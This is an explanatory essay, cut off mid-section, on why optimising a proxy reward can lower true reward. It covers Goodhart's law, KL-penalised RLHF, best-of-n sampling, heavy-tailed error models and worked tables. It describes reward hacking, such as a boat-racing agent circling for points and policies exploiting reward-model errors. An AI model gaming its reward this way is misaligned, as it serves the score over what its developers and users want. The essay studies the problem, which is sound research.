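# Why optimising a proxy reward can start to reduce what people want

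## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Overoptimisation occurs when a developer keeps optimising an AI system to score higher on a measure and, past a certain point, the outcomes that the measure stood for get worse. It is one form of reward hacking, a looser term for cases in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Overoptimisation can happen because developers can rarely compute what they want. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, for example, so developers write or train a formula for something related and optimise that.

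The worry is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an account reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist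 Donald Campbell had made a harsher claim in the 1970s, that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

These wordings differ in meaning. Goodhart's and Strathern's mean that the measure stops tracking what it used to track. Campbell's adds that the activity itself is damaged. None of them implies that people end up worse off than if nobody had used the measure, which would be a third and stronger claim. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish these three claims.

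### Rewards and policies

A reward is a number assigned to an outcome. The true reward is how good the outcome is by the standard people care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the measurable score that a developer optimises in its place. In a boat-racing game, the proxy reward might be the points on the screen and the true reward how well the boat finishes the race. One well-known agent learned to circle for points and never finished. The error for an outcome is its proxy reward minus its true reward.

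A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A language model's policy gives a probability for every possible response to a prompt, so changing the policy moves probability from some responses to others. The reference policy is the policy before anyone optimised it against the proxy. When a system acts over many steps, as a robot does, the return is the sum of the rewards from those steps, usually with later ones counted a little less.

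Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish three sources of proxy rewards for language models. People can compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, another AI model can do the comparing, or a program can check the result, for instance by running tests on code or matching a final answer in mathematics. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer ignores how the model got there, so a lucky guess with invented working gets the same score as a proof.

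Comparisons alone do not give a score for a new response, so developers train a reward model: a separate network that reads a response and outputs a number. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of preferring the higher one; a gap of 0.02 corresponds to 50.5 per cent, which is barely distinguishable from a coin toss.

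Only differences between scores enter that formula, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this kind of case to show that error is not harmful in itself. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it ranks every output correctly, and choosing by it cannot systematically lower the true reward. Error does harm only when it varies between outputs in a way that makes optimisation favour the wrong ones.

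### Ways of pushing on a proxy

The simplest way to optimise a proxy reward is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the model. The system draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy, and returns the one with the highest score. This method can compete with retraining. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers beat the version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning.

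In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, the proxy scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many times, so a response that the reference policy would almost never have produced can become routine by the end of training.

The number of samples and the number of training steps both measure optimisation pressure, but in different currencies. To compare them, researchers measure how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, using the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

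KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(z) log( π(z) / π₀(z) ).

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and the sum runs over all responses z. The value is zero when the two policies match, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, if a developer filters the reference policy's output to keep only a set of responses that together made up 2 per cent of it, the filtered policy is log 50, or about 3.9 nats, from the reference policy.

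For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 nats for n = 64. Because the logarithm grows slowly, reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per question, by OpenAI's calculation. Developers who want to optimise further than that generally use reinforcement learning.

KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not how much harm the change has done. As Wahi argues, a policy can move a long way without loss in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or move a short way and reach a flaw in the proxy.

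### Three meanings of "correlation"

Nobody would adopt a proxy that didn't correlate with the true reward. But people use "correlation" for three different measurements, and they cite evidence about one as if it settled the others.

The base correlation is the correlation between proxy reward and true reward across the outputs that the reference policy ordinarily produces, weighted by how often it produces them. It is the correlation designers usually have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward under some base policy. Its example is average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes, which is sensible given how people normally drive. The definition puts almost no constraint on how far the proxy and true reward can disagree in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

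The correlation at the top is the correlation between proxy reward and true reward among outputs whose proxy rewards are already very high. An ordinary sample contains few such outputs, so they have little influence on the base correlation, but strong optimisation produces almost only outputs of this kind.

The correlation along the path describes whether the policy's average proxy reward and average true reward move in the same direction as optimisation pressure increases. Measuring it means raising the pressure in steps and recording both averages at each step, rather than comparing individual outputs. This is the correlation that matters when a developer asks whether further training will help.

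Any one of these can be positive while another is negative. The correlation along the path can also change sign partway. In the standard account of overoptimisation, it is positive at low pressure and negative at high pressure. The peak is the pressure at which average true reward is highest. The break-even point is the higher pressure at which average true reward has fallen back to the level of the reference policy, leaving no net gain from the optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured such a rise and fall in language models. A developer watching only the proxy can't see when the run passes either point. According to the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training from human feedback, the run looks healthy throughout because the training reward keeps climbing.

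### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) includes an example small enough to check by hand. A model can give only three responses to a prompt. The proxy reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that happened to please the people who supplied the comparisons. The third response is poor but has a lot of that feature.

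| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

By the usual test this is an excellent proxy. Its base correlation with the true reward is about 0.88, because 98 per cent of the time the choice is between good and middling, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Between the two highest scorers, good and exploit, the correlation is −1. (With only two points a correlation can only be +1 or −1, so the sign is what carries the information.)

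In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly maximise the average proxy reward minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(t × proxy reward), with t = 1/λ, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A larger t means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. The solution is easy to calculate for three responses, but for a real language model the rescaling would require an infeasible sum over every possible text, so training only approximates it. Gans works out the two ends of the process, and the same formula gives the values in between.

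| t | Good | Middling | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 20 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 29 | 91.7% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 121 | 68.5% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 0.626 | 0.743 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
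| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

At first, optimisation mostly takes probability from the middling response. Nearly all of it goes to the good response, so average true reward rises from 0.74 to 0.86. By about t = 29, the middling response has almost no probability left. From then on, probability moves from the good response to the exploit, which has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Average true reward falls to 0.78 at t = 100, returns to its starting value of 0.74 at about t = 121, reaches 0.55 at t = 200, and continues towards 0.40. Between t = 29 and t = 200, average proxy reward rises by 0.015 while average true reward falls by 0.31.

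True reward also rises and then falls with best-of-n sampling on the same three responses. It peaks at 0.844 when n = 4, and from n = 19 onwards the selected response is worse on average than a single unselected one.

One formula connects the three correlations. Under this kind of reweighting, the rate at which average true reward changes with t equals the covariance between true and proxy reward under the policy at that t. (Covariance is correlation before rescaling and has the same sign.) Average proxy reward changes at a rate equal to its variance, which is never negative, so it never falls. At t = 0 the policy is the reference policy, so a positive base correlation guarantees some early improvement in true reward. It doesn't guarantee any later improvement, because increasing t changes the mixture of outputs over which the covariance is calculated, and average true reward peaks where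 that covariance reaches zero.

### What counts as hacking, and what the example leaves open

Researchers put the threshold for "reward hacking" at different points on this curve, which explains a good deal of their apparent disagreement. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, put it at the peak, which they call the hacking threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues require the optimised policy to do worse than the base policy, which puts the threshold at the break-even point. So at t = 100 Gans's model is hacking its reward by the first definition but not the second, although everyone would agree on the numbers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard. They call a proxy "unhackable" if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy while lowering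 the true reward. They prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, this can hold only if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes it useless as a standard for real proxies.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the curve of true reward as optimisation pressure increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. They also state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for a broad class of methods, including best-of-n. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. A counterexample can be made by adding to Gans's example a fourth response with a proxy reward of 0.66, a true reward of 1.0 and a starting probability of one in ten billion. True reward then rises, falls to about 0.4 as the exploit takes over, and rises again towards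 1.0 when the pressure becomes extreme. An observed decline therefore does not prove what would happen at much higher pressure, though it would be hard to justify relying on a second rise in a product.

The exploit's rarity also matters. If its starting probability were one in a million instead of one in fifty, best-of-n would not reach its break-even point until n was about 357,000, far more samples than anyone draws for a chatbot's reply. The end point would still be 0.40. Whether "eventually" is a practical concern depends on how rare the exploits are and how strongly developers optimise the proxy, and a three-line table cannot show either.

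The example is also sensitive to small changes in proxy reward. If the exploit's proxy reward were 0.61 instead of 0.64, with everything else unchanged, true reward would climb steadily towards 0.90 with no decline. This change of 0.03, in the score of a response that the model gave 2 per cent of the time, determines whether unlimited optimisation ends with a true reward of 0.90 or 0.40. The size of the error doesn't explain the difference, since the largest error in the table, −0.28, belongs to the good response. If these were Bradley–Terry scores, the exploit's 0.02 lead over the good response would mean that it was preferred in 50.5 per cent of comparisons, and a developer would need thousands of judgements to distinguish that from no preference.

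Gans chose numbers that show a decline can happen. How far real systems behave this way depends on two claims. The first is that true reward eventually falls, rather than levelling off, as optimisation pressure on an imperfect proxy rises. The second is that small errors in the reward can cause large errors in behaviour. Neither claim implies the other. A proxy with large, obvious errors could produce a decline even if behaviour were not especially sensitive to small ones, and a tiny error could ruin a policy from the first step, with no early improvement.

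## Probability theory: what selecting the highest scores does to the correlation

Gans chose his errors by hand. A more general approach is to treat the error as random and work out which kinds of random error produce a decline. In the usual model, an output's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error, and optimisation means keeping only the top fraction of outputs by proxy reward. Keeping the top 1 per cent moves the policy log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference policy. Keeping one output in a million moves it 13.8 nats, which is further than best-of-n sampling goes in practice.

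### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can go wrong, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) summarises. Two of them are regressional and extremal Goodhart. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for random error, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches outputs outside the range where the correlation held.

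In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the true reward are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the true reward. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. The fourth kind, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

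The random-error model describes regressional Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* says seems the easiest kind to beat. Even for this kind, the result depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur.

### Bell curves: the correlation fades but the gains continue

Suppose that true reward and error are independent and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among outputs with a proxy reward of m, the average true reward is

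m × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

On average, true reward makes up the same fraction of an output's score as it does of the proxy's variance. If that fraction is 0.81, outputs that score 3 have an average true reward of 2.43 and an average error of 0.57. The fraction is the same at every score, so raising the threshold always raises the average true reward of the outputs above it.

The base correlation is the square root of the share, so a share of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. The table shows this case, with rewards in standard deviations of true reward.

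| Outputs kept | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Top 50% | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 0.65 |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 2.96 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.74 | 3.03 | 0.47 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 5.50 | 4.45 | 0.36 |

The correlation shrinks because the remaining scores are bunched just above the threshold. Outputs with the same score still differ in true reward as much as before, so the small differences in score explain less of the variation in true reward. The correlation at the top has fallen from 0.90 to 0.36 without any harm, and the correlation along the path has stayed positive throughout, so a collapse in the correlation at the top is poor evidence of overoptimisation.

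El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation in this case tends to zero, but extremely slowly. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true reward. They estimate that the proxy remains informative until the fraction of outputs kept falls to about exp(−1/(2ε²)). If the correlation is 0.99 before selection, that fraction is two in a hundred billion, and the correlation among the outputs kept is still about 0.7.

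### Errors with longer tails

Bell curves thin out very fast. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a value known to be at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1 per cent chance of being at least five above. If true reward and error both follow bell curves, the likeliest way to get a very high proxy reward is therefore a fairly high true reward together with a fairly high error. With other distributions, a very high proxy reward need not combine the two.

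El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine several of them, starting with a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one case the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks by a constant factor with each additional unit. In another it follows a power law, so the chance of an error of at least x is proportional to 1/x^(b−1) for some exponent b. This tail is heavy, meaning that it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The next table compares the two cases, using b = 3.5 for the power law. The errors have the same variance in both, set so that the base correlation is 0.89.

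| Outputs kept | Average true reward, exponential error | Average true reward, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| One in a million | 0.85 | 0.51 |

As selection gets stronger, true reward rises and then levels off if the proxy's error is exponential. If the error follows a power law, true reward rises higher, peaks when around the top 10 per cent is kept, and then loses nearly everything it gained. The power-law proxy is better under moderate selection because most of its errors are small and a few enormous ones make up the variance. It would therefore do better in a test that kept only the top tenth, even though it fails under stronger selection.

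Both patterns depend on how a better output's advantage changes as the threshold rises. Take one output with a true reward of 0.9 and another with 0.3. To pass a threshold of 2, the first needs an error of at least 1.1 and the second an error of at least 1.7. Under the exponential error in the table, the better output is 56 times as likely to pass. That ratio is the same at any higher threshold, so raising the threshold further does not change the mix of outputs that pass. Under the power law, the better output is about three times as likely to pass a threshold of 2 but only 8 per cent more likely to pass a threshold of 20, because the extra 0.6 of error that the worse output needs is small compared with 20. As the threshold rises under the power law, selection therefore favours good outputs less and less, and the outputs that pass come to resemble an unselected sample.

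The power law also makes the correlation among the survivors negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this with a formula for the average proxy reward of selected outputs whose true reward is g:

E[proxy | proxy ≥ m, true = g] = m + (m − g)/(b − 2).

It holds once the threshold m is high enough that every output needs an unusually large error to pass. Under a power law, errors that exceed some level exceed it on average by an amount proportional to that level. With b = 3.5 and m = 3, an output with g = 0 needs an error of at least 3 and overshoots by 2 on average, giving an average score of 5. An output with g = 1 needs an error of only 2 and overshoots by 1.33, giving 4.33. So among outputs that pass, the worse ones tend to have the higher scores. (An exponential error overshoots by the same amount whatever the level, which makes the correlation exactly zero, and a bell-curve error overshoots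 by less at higher levels, which keeps it positive.)

In the table's power-law case, the correlation among the top 1 per cent is about −0.17, and it can reach about −0.5 when b is near 4 and the errors are small overall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a correlation near zero the weak form of Goodhart's law and a negative correlation the strong form.

### How far is it safe to select?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that the fraction of outputs kept should be no smaller than ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the base correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction is about the top 48 per cent, and with 0.99 it is about the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any real proxy could reach.

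The rule assumes an independent error with a power-law tail and a true reward with an upper bound. With bell-curve errors, there is no such limit on selection. Even under its own assumptions, the rule is too cautious. Its formulas mis-scale the variance of an evenly spread true reward, which makes the error's standard deviation twelve times too large for the stated correlation. With the scaling corrected and b = 3.5, true reward peaks when selecting about the top 10 per cent for a correlation of 0.89 and the top 3.5 per cent for 0.99. The rule would stop at 52 and 14 per cent, respectively. True reward still rises and then falls after the correction, but the percentages shouldn't guide practice.

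If true reward also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the true reward's tail is heavier, the highest scores belong to truly exceptional outputs, and the correlation at the top tends towards 1. If the error's tail is heavier, the highest scores are mostly error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation then always turns negative, but the constant in their formula has the required sign only if the two exponents differ by more than one. With a smaller difference, rare, excellent outputs keep raising the average.

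The harm can also appear only when selection is very strong. In an example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, a developer following the rule of thumb would stop at selecting one output in 256, but the strong form appears only at around one in four million, so a developer using any ordinary level of selection would never see it.

### Independent error cannot make things worse than no selection

Neither column of the second table falls below 0.50, the average true reward of all outputs. Selection cannot lower this average when the error is independent of true reward. Because of that independence, the outputs with any particular error x have the same average true reward before selection as all outputs do. Selection then removes those with a true reward below m − x, and removing the lowest members of a group cannot reduce its average. This holds for every value of x, so the average for all the selected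 outputs cannot be lower than the average for all outputs.

An independent error can make a proxy stop helping and, if its tail is heavy enough, can make further optimisation harmful. It cannot make average true reward lower than it would be with no optimisation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that average true reward returns exactly to its unselected level in the limit of strong selection, provided that the error's tail is heavier than the true reward's by more than a linear factor. Although "catastrophic" suggests a worse outcome, an author comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* compares the term with "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on a second task loses its ability at the first and does no better than chance.

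Their theorem also helps with a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve, in which the error is log-normal. In their numerical calculations, true reward rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, but they doubted that the calculations were reliable. A log-normal distribution has a heavy tail and the true reward in this case is bounded, so the theorem implies that any second rise must be temporary.

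### Error that depends on true reward

Selecting the highest proxy scores can push average true reward below its starting point only if the proxy's error is related to the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which true reward is never positive and very negative values are exponentially rare. At every level of true reward, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so a developer who checked the proxy's bias and accuracy at each level would find nothing wrong. But the exponent of the error's tail is 5 where true reward is 0, 4.5 where it is −1 and 4.1 where it is −9. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, so extreme errors are somewhat more common among worse outputs. As the selection threshold rises, the outputs that pass come increasingly from the levels with the heaviest tails, and their average true reward falls without limit.

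El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a less contrived case, a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown. The proxy measures the user's satisfaction correctly except that it underestimates how quickly the user's preferences shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true reward correlated at 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy reward, 61,099, had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward of any candidate was 56,539.

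This kind of failure doesn't require heavy tails. The errors in Gans's example are bounded, so their tails can't be heavy, but true reward still ended far below where it started because the only response with a positive error was also the worst. One reason to expect such errors is competition for resources, since effort spent on raising the score is taken from the work itself.

Dependence alone doesn't guarantee a decline, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let true reward and error follow bell curves that are correlated with each other. For a high threshold m, average true reward is then approximately

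m × (Var(true) + Cov) / (Var(true) + Var(error) + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between true reward and error. As long as true reward varies more than error does, this coefficient is positive, and true reward rises without limit. A negative covariance usually helps, since a high score then has to overcome an error that tends to pull it down. In a world of joint bell curves, a proxy that is helpful at first remains helpful. The dependence that causes a decline must be of a kind that shows up among extreme outputs and that a covariance measured on ordinary ones can miss.

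Their second case has that property. True reward follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and the error has a power-law tail in which large errors occur mostly alongside small true rewards. When the threshold m is very high, the average true reward among the selected outputs is roughly proportional to 1/m^(b−1). If the smallest possible error is 1 and the threshold is 100, that average is about 0.0001 when b = 3 and about 0.000001 when b = 4.

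The second figure is for the lighter-tailed errors, so the pattern is the reverse of the one for independent errors. In this model, when b is larger, an error of a given size requires a true reward even closer to zero. So a developer who knew only that one proxy had lighter-tailed errors than another could not conclude that it was safer.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" differently from the 2024 paper. They call Goodhart's law strong when average true reward tends to its lowest possible value, and weak when it only stays below its highest. The power-law column in the second table is therefore strong by the 2024 paper's definition and weak by theirs. They call the bell-curve case "benign" because true reward continues to grow even as the correlation disappears.

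### What a limit on KL divergence can guarantee

A KL penalty is usually meant to limit how much a policy can exploit the proxy's errors by keeping it close to the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues show that whether this works depends on how heavy-tailed the error is.

The proof for heavy tails works by construction. For example, the chance of an error of at least x might be 1/x^2.5, for x above 1. A policy that copies the reference policy 99 per cent of the time and otherwise produces outputs with errors above 1,000 has an average proxy reward about 17 higher, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.12 nats. If it instead deviates only once in 100,000 times, but with errors above a million, the average gain is still about 17 and the KL divergence falls to 0.0002 nats. By making the errors larger and rarer in this way, a policy can achieve any average proxy reward at a KL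 divergence as close to zero as desired.

If the error follows a bell curve, the same method requires more KL divergence as the targeted errors get larger. Raising the average error by one standard deviation takes about 5 nats when aiming for errors above 10 standard deviations, and about 50 nats when aiming for errors above 100.

In the heavy-tailed case, true reward hardly changes, provided that its own tail is light. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so the limit does prevent a disaster, but it doesn't direct the permitted change towards better outputs. A developer would see a very high proxy reward, a tiny KL divergence and no improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both the proxy reward and the divergence grow. They are more worried about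 a fixed cap on the divergence, because a policy that has reached the cap can raise the proxy reward further by making its rare errors more extreme and letting quality decline.

Optimising the proxy works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Optimisation reweights each output by exp(t × proxy reward), as in Gans's example, and this factor is the product of exp(t × true reward) and exp(t × error). True reward and error therefore remain independent if they started out that way, and true reward ends up with the same distribution as if the developer had optimised it directly with the same t. Part of the KL divergence comes from increasing the error, but this does not lower true reward.

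This requires exp(t × error) to have a finite average. That average is finite for every t if the error follows a bell curve, but for no positive t if the error has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem that if true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, as did the small model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the chatbot's policy that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL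 divergence, while raising average proxy reward by about 0.02.

These measurements make a heavy tail unlikely for those two models, although a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. They are also measurements of the proxy reward, because nobody could observe the error itself. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed proxy strong evidence of a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed proxy only if a heavy tail in the true reward cancelled it out.

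But if errors are light-tailed and independent, Gao and colleagues should not have seen true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, because people may dislike the text that activates a reward model's mistaken preferences. They say the OpenAI reward models in that experiment may also have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones. Only the first explanation would allow true reward to fall below its starting point.

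### A proxy that cannot mislead on average

One kind of proxy, which comes from a problem in business decisions, avoids the decline altogether. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because a high estimate is more likely than others to contain an upward error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for equally good options. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with ten options by 1.54.

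The selected option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. For the best option this excess is zero on average, so for the selected option it is at least zero on average.

Under this curse, the proxy reward overstates the true reward, but the true reward need not fall. In the example with equal options, the analyst expects too much from the option with the highest estimate but loses nothing by choosing it. In the bell-curve table, the average proxy reward overstates the average true reward at every level of selection, but both keep rising as selection gets stronger.

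Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with the expected true value, given the estimate and whatever else the analyst knows, before choosing. If true values and errors follow bell curves and the estimates are equally reliable, this shrinks every estimate towards the average by the same proportion, so the expectations become realistic but the choice stays the same. If the estimates differ in reliability, the choice can change. Suppose true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 becomes 1.5, while an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 9 becomes 0.4.

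The remedy has a larger effect when the error is heavy-tailed. In the power-law case from the second table, the expected true reward is 0.94 at a score of 1.1 but only 0.62 at a score of 3, because a score that high must be mostly error. A proxy corrected to give the expected true reward would therefore rank the output that scored 3 below the one that scored 1.1. Selecting on it would favour outputs that scored near 1.1 and discard the outputs with extreme scores that cause the decline.

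*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Suppose each response's proxy reward is its expected true reward given the preference data. Then any policy that chooses responses based on those data has an average true reward equal to its average proxy reward, however hard it has been optimised. Raising one raises the other by the same amount, so there is no peak or break-even point. Individual responses can still turn out worse than their scores, but the errors cancel on average.

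The proof needs the set of available responses to be independent of both the true rewards and the data. If someone who knows which responses are overrated decides what the policy can choose from, a response's availability is itself evidence against it, which the proxy does not account for. The expectations must also come from the right probabilities, and Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy by asking where an analyst would get them. A mistake about the tail of the error distribution is enough to make the remedy fail. A developer who assumed bell-curve errors when the real ones followed a power law would lower the high scores without changing their order, so selecting the highest would lead to the same decline as before.

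## Theory of choice under limits: why true reward falls instead of levelling off

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true reward can undo the gains from optimisation. Such errors cannot take true reward below its starting level, though. It can fall that far only if the errors tend to make the proxy overrate bad outcomes. It isn't obvious why they should, since an error could just as well make the proxy underrate something excellent.

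### The sign question

The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong raised this objection in a blog post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*. He accepts that maximising a proxy U will almost certainly raise the true reward V less than maximising V would, which is close to a tautology. He denies that the imperfection of U explains why V should eventually fall. For any U and V that show a decline, he defines another possible true reward,

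V′ = 2U − V.

V′ equals U wherever V does, and when V drops below U, V′ rises above U by the same amount. Suppose optimisation raises U from 10 to 12 while V falls from 10 to 9. V′ then rises from 10 to 15. If V′ were the true reward, the same proxy would have the same record under familiar conditions, but optimising it hard would produce better results than anyone expected. Armstrong argues that people who expect V to fall must be relying on some knowledge about human values in particular.

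The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues about turning points doesn't settle the matter, because it applies equally well if every true reward changes sign.

Several commenters replied that V and V′ are not on an equal footing, because people chose U to track V. For example, economists use GDP as a proxy for human flourishing. Nobody wants "twice GDP minus flourishing", and anyone who did would be unlikely to choose GDP to measure it. One commenter compared the situation to shooting at a target with sights that are an inch off. As the shots move from far left towards the point of aim, they approach the bullseye, pass it, and end up an inch to the right. In this comparison, V′ is like a target painted around the bullet hole afterwards.

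The shooting example produces a peak and a decline, but the last shot is still only an inch from the bullseye, far better than a shot in a random direction. The same commenter thought that disaster required leaving out a whole dimension, such as how far the bullet should travel. Armstrong answered that V and V′ are almost equally complex and fit U equally well in familiar conditions, so the expected fall still needed an explanation. He seems right, because how people select proxies explains why V′ would be a strange thing to want, but not why V would fall a lot.

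Another answer amounts to extremal Goodhart followed by regression to the mean. Once optimisation leaves the range in which people observed the correlation between the proxy U and the true reward V, there is no reason for the correlation to hold, so V should return to its average. Whether this is a disaster depends on how that average compares with V's present value.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two robots that act without any information about what people want. An untrained neural network controls the first, a humanoid, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is extremely capable and rearranges the world to maximise an arbitrary function of its camera images, which probably destroys most of what people value. They assume that the present is far better than the world the second robot would produce.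 If so, a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed proxy achieves less true reward than the harmless robot, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. (A person's choice between two responses supplies at most one bit.) Marklund and colleagues also prove that an optimiser with the right, limited amount of capability produces valuable outcomes.

Their result covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system reaches them. They assume the gap exists and support this assumption with examples. The assumption is plausible for a system that can make large changes to the world, but much less so for a chatbot that can do no worse than write a bad paragraph.

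A commenter also suggested a more ordinary reason why true reward falls: getting more of one thing usually means giving up something else. The best-known formal answer is based on this idea.

### Goods that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which people value. The proxy depends on only some of them. Every attribute uses resources, so once all resources are in use, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

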